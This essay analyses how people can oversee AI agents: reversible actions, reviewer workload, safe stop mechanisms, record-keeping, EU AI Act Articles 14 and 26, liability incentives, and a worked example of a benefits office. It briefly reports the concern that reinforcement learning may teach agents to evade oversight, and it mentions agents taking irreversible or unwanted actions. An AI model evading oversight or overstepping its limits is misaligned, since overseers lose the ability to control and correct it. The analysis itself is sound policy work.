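A person has to exercise control at or before the step that the legal rule depends on. A recruiter who sees only the applicants an agent has shortlisted is too late to decide on the others. Designers should therefore start by listing everything the agent does that could have legal consequences. Nannini and colleagues similarly think a provider's basic task is to list the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

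Such a list also shows which acts nobody can undo. A person should review those in advance, while a later check may be enough for the rest. Designers can often make an act reversible. If "delete" moves a folder to a bin for 30 days, the museum can restore its photographs after a careless approval. An email can wait in an outbox for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it. A payment to a fraudster is much harder to recover.

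Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that an agent should be allowed to do more only where there is evidence that its authority is limited, that people will detect its failures and that they can recover from them safely. They found stronger evidence that agents can take more kinds of action than evidence that agents complete tasks reliably or recover from mistakes.

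Approving every act isn't practical when an agent does hundreds of small things. Baum and colleagues describe an appointments agent that handles dozens of items an hour. A researcher who had to approve each one would have no reason to use it, but if she checked only the weekly totals, she would find out too late that it had been turning her students away. Baum and colleagues suggest that she set rules and priorities beforehand, let the agent act within them, and revise the rules after inspecting its log. The rules would include "escalation conditions" under which the agent must ask her first, which might include declining a second meeting with the same student.

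Managers have long supervised people in this way. But an employee learns much of what a manager cares about from training and conversation, whereas the researcher has to spell it out for the agent. She might leave something out, or the agent might misinterpret or break a rule. She might also miss the problem in the log. If the agent broke a clear rule, its developer may be more to blame than she is.

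### What the reviewer needs

According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink uses three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, working environment, and understanding of the system.

To understand what they are approving, reviewers need information from sources besides the agent. An agent that has misunderstood a task will probably also describe it wrongly, so its summary is a poor basis for approval. Before a deletion, ordinary software could list the files, their owners and whether other copies exist. Afterwards, the reviewer should be able to compare the result with what the user asked for.

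The time a reviewer needs depends on the work. A manager can measure how long competent employees take to decide typical cases without the agent, then limit the number of cases accordingly. If the agent produces more than the reviewers can handle, the extra cases should wait. If the agent's draft takes effect automatically when nobody has reached the case by the end of the day, a busy reviewer approves cases by doing nothing.

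Reviewers lose practice once an AI agent does the work, a problem the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) also describes. An organisation can reduce the problem by having reviewers decide some cases before they see the agent's answer. This takes longer, but it also lets the organisation regularly compare the reviewers' decisions with the agent's.

An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues, more pessimistically, that the law can't make people intervene at exactly the moment a system fails, because that is when they are least prepared. It describes the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the autothrottle malfunctioned and the pilots, who were used to a reliable system, did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover. The article's argument is a good one against relying on somebody who only watches,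 but it is weaker against giving that person regular work to do.

A reviewer who must write a page of reasons for each refusal but can approve with one click has a strong reason not to use their formal authority to refuse. Asking for brief reasons in both cases would be fairer, though it would slow approvals.

### Stopping an agent and recording what happened

A stop button has to leave the system in a safe state. A robotaxi that stops in a junction may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. If someone stops an agent while it is moving 10,000 customer records between databases, some records may end up in neither. The agent could copy the records in small batches and delete the originals only after checking the copies, so that a person could stop it between batches without losing any records.

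The button also has to work if the agent malfunctions. Cutting off the agent's access to files and accounts is more reliable than telling it to stop. Nannini and colleagues want limits on an agent's privileges to be enforced outside the AI model for a similar reason. They also warn that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful results, may teach an agent to evade oversight. Even a working button is not enough, as George McGee's working brake pedal shows, and Zhu and Cai caution against treating one as proof of effective control.

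An organisation should record what the reviewer saw and chose, as well as what the agent did. If the reviewer's screen displayed a false reading, the record would show that she could not have known about the danger. The record should also cover earlier choices, such as who decided how many reviewers to employ and what warnings that person had received, because investigators are otherwise likely to look no further than the last person who clicked.

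One drawback of detailed records is that they involve some surveillance of employees. A company also may not want to create evidence that its managers ignored a warning, so the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to keep good records voluntarily.

### What better supervision cannot change

When a rule depends on the means used, better supervision does not change the classification. Under the FCC's reasoning, an AI voice that opens a company's sales calls is still an artificial voice, even if an employee listens with ample time, full authority to intervene and a reliable way to stop the call. In the US Copyright Office's view, studying a generated picture for a week would not make someone its author.

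The employee could still stop the AI from making false promises to customers. But hiring her does not let the company avoid the rule on artificial voices, even if that was the reason it hired her.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act includes several of these requirements. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and some AI in regulated products. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

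Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
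- interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state"

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the deployer also may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work.

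The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must usually tell them.

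These duties cover most of the design requirements but do little to address workload. Article 26 lets deployers decide how to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, and neither article sets a minimum time per case. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with 400 files a day lacks "necessary support", but would have to establish the limit.

The rule on automation bias is also weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard it is to enforce a duty about awareness, and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers. A provider might comply by displaying a warning, but the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment were warned about discrimination and still followed the biased AI as often as the fair one.

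### When Article 14 applies, and to which agents

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

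The Act's high-risk rules will generally apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it indefinitely without Article 14 applying, provided its design doesn't change significantly. Avoiding such changes may be difficult with an AI agent, because developers often replace the underlying model.

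The same reform weakened an existing duty. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now only have to support staff in developing that knowledge and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Until Article 26 applies, the Act therefore sets few competence requirements for most reviewers.

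The Act does not define an AI agent. The amending regulation lists "Agentic AI" in its codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, under emerging technologies that no other code covers. But Nannini and colleagues explain that agents clearly meet the Act's definition of an AI system, and that their legal treatment depends on what they do. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that tidies a design studio's storage ordinarily is not, so Article 14 would not have protected the museum.

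Article 14 requires effective oversight of high-risk agents "during the period in which they are in use," but it isn't obvious what this involves. If it meant approving every step, few agents would be practical. Baum and colleagues argue that setting rules in advance can count as oversight, because the person still influences how the agent behaves while it operates. This seems right if the rules also specify when the agent should ask for help and a person can interrupt it. Otherwise, it would be hard to meet the requirement that a person be able to intervene or stop the system.

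As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A reviewer can hardly understand a system's limits if its provider doesn't know how they have changed.

### The liability sponge

Fink objects that oversight rules can harm the overseer. Civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI but lack the time or understanding to influence them, which she describes as setting the human up for failure. Critics call someone in this position a "liability sponge", because they absorb liability that would otherwise fall on the organisation or its supplier. The term resembles Elish's "moral crumple zone", but it concerns legal consequences more than blame.

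The metaphor needs some qualification. Employees who make careless mistakes seldom pay the damages. They are more likely to lose a job or a professional licence or, in rare cases, to be prosecuted, as Rafaela Vasquez was. Financial liability often shifts from one company to another. For example, if a hospital's doctor approves a bad recommendation from software, the supplier can blame the doctor, and the hospital may have to pay.

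*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports Fink's concern by showing that systems with a human in the loop can fail for reasons outside that person's control. It recommends that the law take account of how different arrangements work, so that this person is not made a scapegoat. For example, a person who can only accept or reject a finished answer has fewer chances to find a mistake than one who can question the system along the way.

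Fink thinks people are poor at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but she still sees a role for them as an "ear" for those affected by it. A caseworker who phones a claimant may learn that a missing payslip is in the post, which the agent's draft would not reveal. She advises organisations to decide what the human is for, choose a task that people do well, and keep the other safeguards.

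### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that oversight rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms and found that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, but that the policies still make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. If critics complain that an algorithm is unreliable, an agency can answer that an official always makes the final decision.

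*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) warns of a related mistake it calls the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a human to address an algorithm's weaknesses, as if the combination would have the strengths of both. Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly criticises Article 14 for presuming that overseers have "almost superhuman capacities".

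Green's claim about people's abilities is a little too general. Reviewers do badly in many studies, but Yan's participants blocked most of an agent's excessive actions when the requests were clear and few. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because we seldom know whether an agency would have abandoned an algorithm if it couldn't point to a human reviewer. The claim is still plausible, even when managers act in good faith, because a manager who believes that staff will catch the mistakes has less reason to check how many there are.

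Green instead proposes institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One advantage of this proposal is that the agency decides whether to use the system before deciding who should watch it. Another is that the decision is made by people who can refuse to buy the system, which a caseworker cannot do. But a committee can approve documents as mechanically as a caseworker approves files. Evidence about one version of an agent may also be out of date after the next update, so the agency would have to repeat its tests. The proposal suits governments better than private companies, which don't normally need public approval to buy software.

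### The incentive problem

Even a well-designed rule may fail if companies save money by following it badly. The problem can be set out as follows:

1. Companies pay for human control mainly when it saves them more than it costs.
2. A nominal reviewer costs much less than an effective one.
3. If any human presence shifts liability away from the company, a nominal reviewer brings the same legal benefit as an effective one.
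4. If human presence never shifts liability, an effective reviewer does not bring that benefit either.
5. So companies will buy nominal presence if any presence shifts liability, and will have less reason to pay for real control if none does.

A company still has some reason to hire an effective reviewer, because preventing harm can save money in other ways. Suppose the company is strictly liable, so it has to compensate everyone its agent harms, whether or not it was careless. If a reviewer costs €60,000 a year and prevents €100,000 of harm, the company should hire her even if no court will ever ask about her. But if only 5% of victims make claims, as Cigna expected with appeals, she saves the company about €5,000 and it won't hire her. Strict liability therefore gives companies a better incentive to prevent car crashes than small, wrongful refusals, which victims are less likely to contest.

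The law could give companies credit only for human control that works. Langer, Lazar and Baum explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that checklists work better for requirements such as adequate documentation than for effective oversight. A regulator could instead test reviewers by planting errors for them to catch. An effective reviewer would then be worth more to the company than a nominal one, which would remove the problem in premise 3. Companies would still try to do well on the test without improving their reviews, so the regulator would have to choose the errors and keep changing them.

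Courts can achieve something similar by making the company prove that its reviewers influenced its decisions, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber. This takes fewer resources than regular testing, but it works only when someone sues, and it may reward companies for good paperwork.

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider proposes shifting liability from humans in the loop to the humans outside it, whose design choices determine whether a product is safe. This is sensible because liability can't improve a design if it falls on someone who can't change the design. For example, the waterworks supervisor could not have bought a second sensor, even if she feared a lawsuit.

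The developer and the deployer of an AI agent can usually change different things. For example, the developer can make the agent list the files it will delete, and the deployer decides how many people check the list. If only the developer had to pay for harm, the deployer could save money by cutting its reviewers. It seems better to make each liable for what it controls and to let the victim recover the full amount from either, so that a dispute between them doesn't delay payment. If a company gave a reviewer too little time, her foreseeable mistake should not reduce its share of the liability. If she had everything she needed and still didn't check the list, it is fair to hold her responsible too.

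None of these answers is enough alone. Liability for outcomes gives companies a reason to prevent harm that victims notice and can prove. Testing is more useful for small errors that nobody reports, which may be the most common kind when an agent makes hundreds of routine decisions a day.

### A hypothetical benefits office

Suppose an AI agent drafts 400 benefit decisions a day for a public office, and 20 of them are wrong. The office's one reviewer works eight hours a day. If she checks every draft, she has 72 seconds for each. At that speed she catches 6 of the 20 errors, so 14 wrong decisions go out.

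The office could instead have software flag the 60 drafts most likely to be wrong, which would give her eight minutes for each. Suppose the flagged drafts contain 15 of the 20 errors and she catches 80% of those, or 12. She misses three, and another five are in drafts she never sees, so eight wrong decisions go out. A third option is to employ seven reviewers, who could spend a little over eight minutes on each of the 400 drafts. If they also caught 80% of the errors, only four would get through.

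| Arrangement | Time per draft | Errors caught | Errors that go out | Drafts nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all 400 drafts | 72 seconds | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| One reviewer, 60 flagged drafts | 8 minutes | 12 | 8 | 340 |
| Seven reviewers, all 400 drafts | 8.4 minutes | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Flagging nearly halves the number of errors that go out without taking any more of the reviewer's time, but the improvement depends on how well the software chooses which drafts to flag. If it chose 60 drafts at random, they would contain about three errors. She would catch two or three of them and about 17 or 18 would go out, which is more than if she checked everything quickly. Flagging works better than checking everything quickly only if the flagged drafts contain at least 7.5 errors on average.

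The office also needs to look for errors in the drafts the reviewer doesn't see. Five errors a day among those drafts would amount to 1,250 in a year of 250 working days. If she also checked five randomly chosen unflagged drafts a day, she would see 100 in 20 working days and could expect one or two to be wrong. At that pace, she might need several months to notice that the error rate had doubled.

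The reviewer fairly clearly decided the 60 flagged cases, provided that she had the file and the authority to change the result. But nobody considered the other 340 claimants individually. The manager who chose the flagging software decided which drafts to check, not whether a particular person qualified for a benefit.

Under the GDPR, the 340 decisions are the office's, but they appear to be based solely on automated processing. Where they significantly affect the claimants, the office would probably need a law that authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. After *SCHUFA*, it should also check whether the agent's draft plays a determining role in the cases the reviewer does see. Under the majority's approach in *Pintarich*, if the statute required an official to reach a conclusion, there might be no decision in the 340 cases unless another provision treated the computer's output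 as the official's. A claimant who had been told that her claim succeeded might then have been granted nothing.

The lower number of errors doesn't settle this, because accuracy doesn't determine whether a person made the decision. The 340 decisions would still be automated if the agent never made a mistake, and a caseworker who thinks about every file has decided them all even if half are wrong. Checking all 400 drafts in 72 seconds each would lead to six more errors a day and might not solve the legal problem either, since a court could regard such a quick review as symbolic.

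The office could choose cases by their consequences as well as by their risk of error. Suppose 80 of the 400 drafts are refusals. The reviewer could spend six minutes on each, phone some of the claimants, and make every refusal a human decision. She would then have no time for the other 320 drafts, some of which would award claimants less than they were due.
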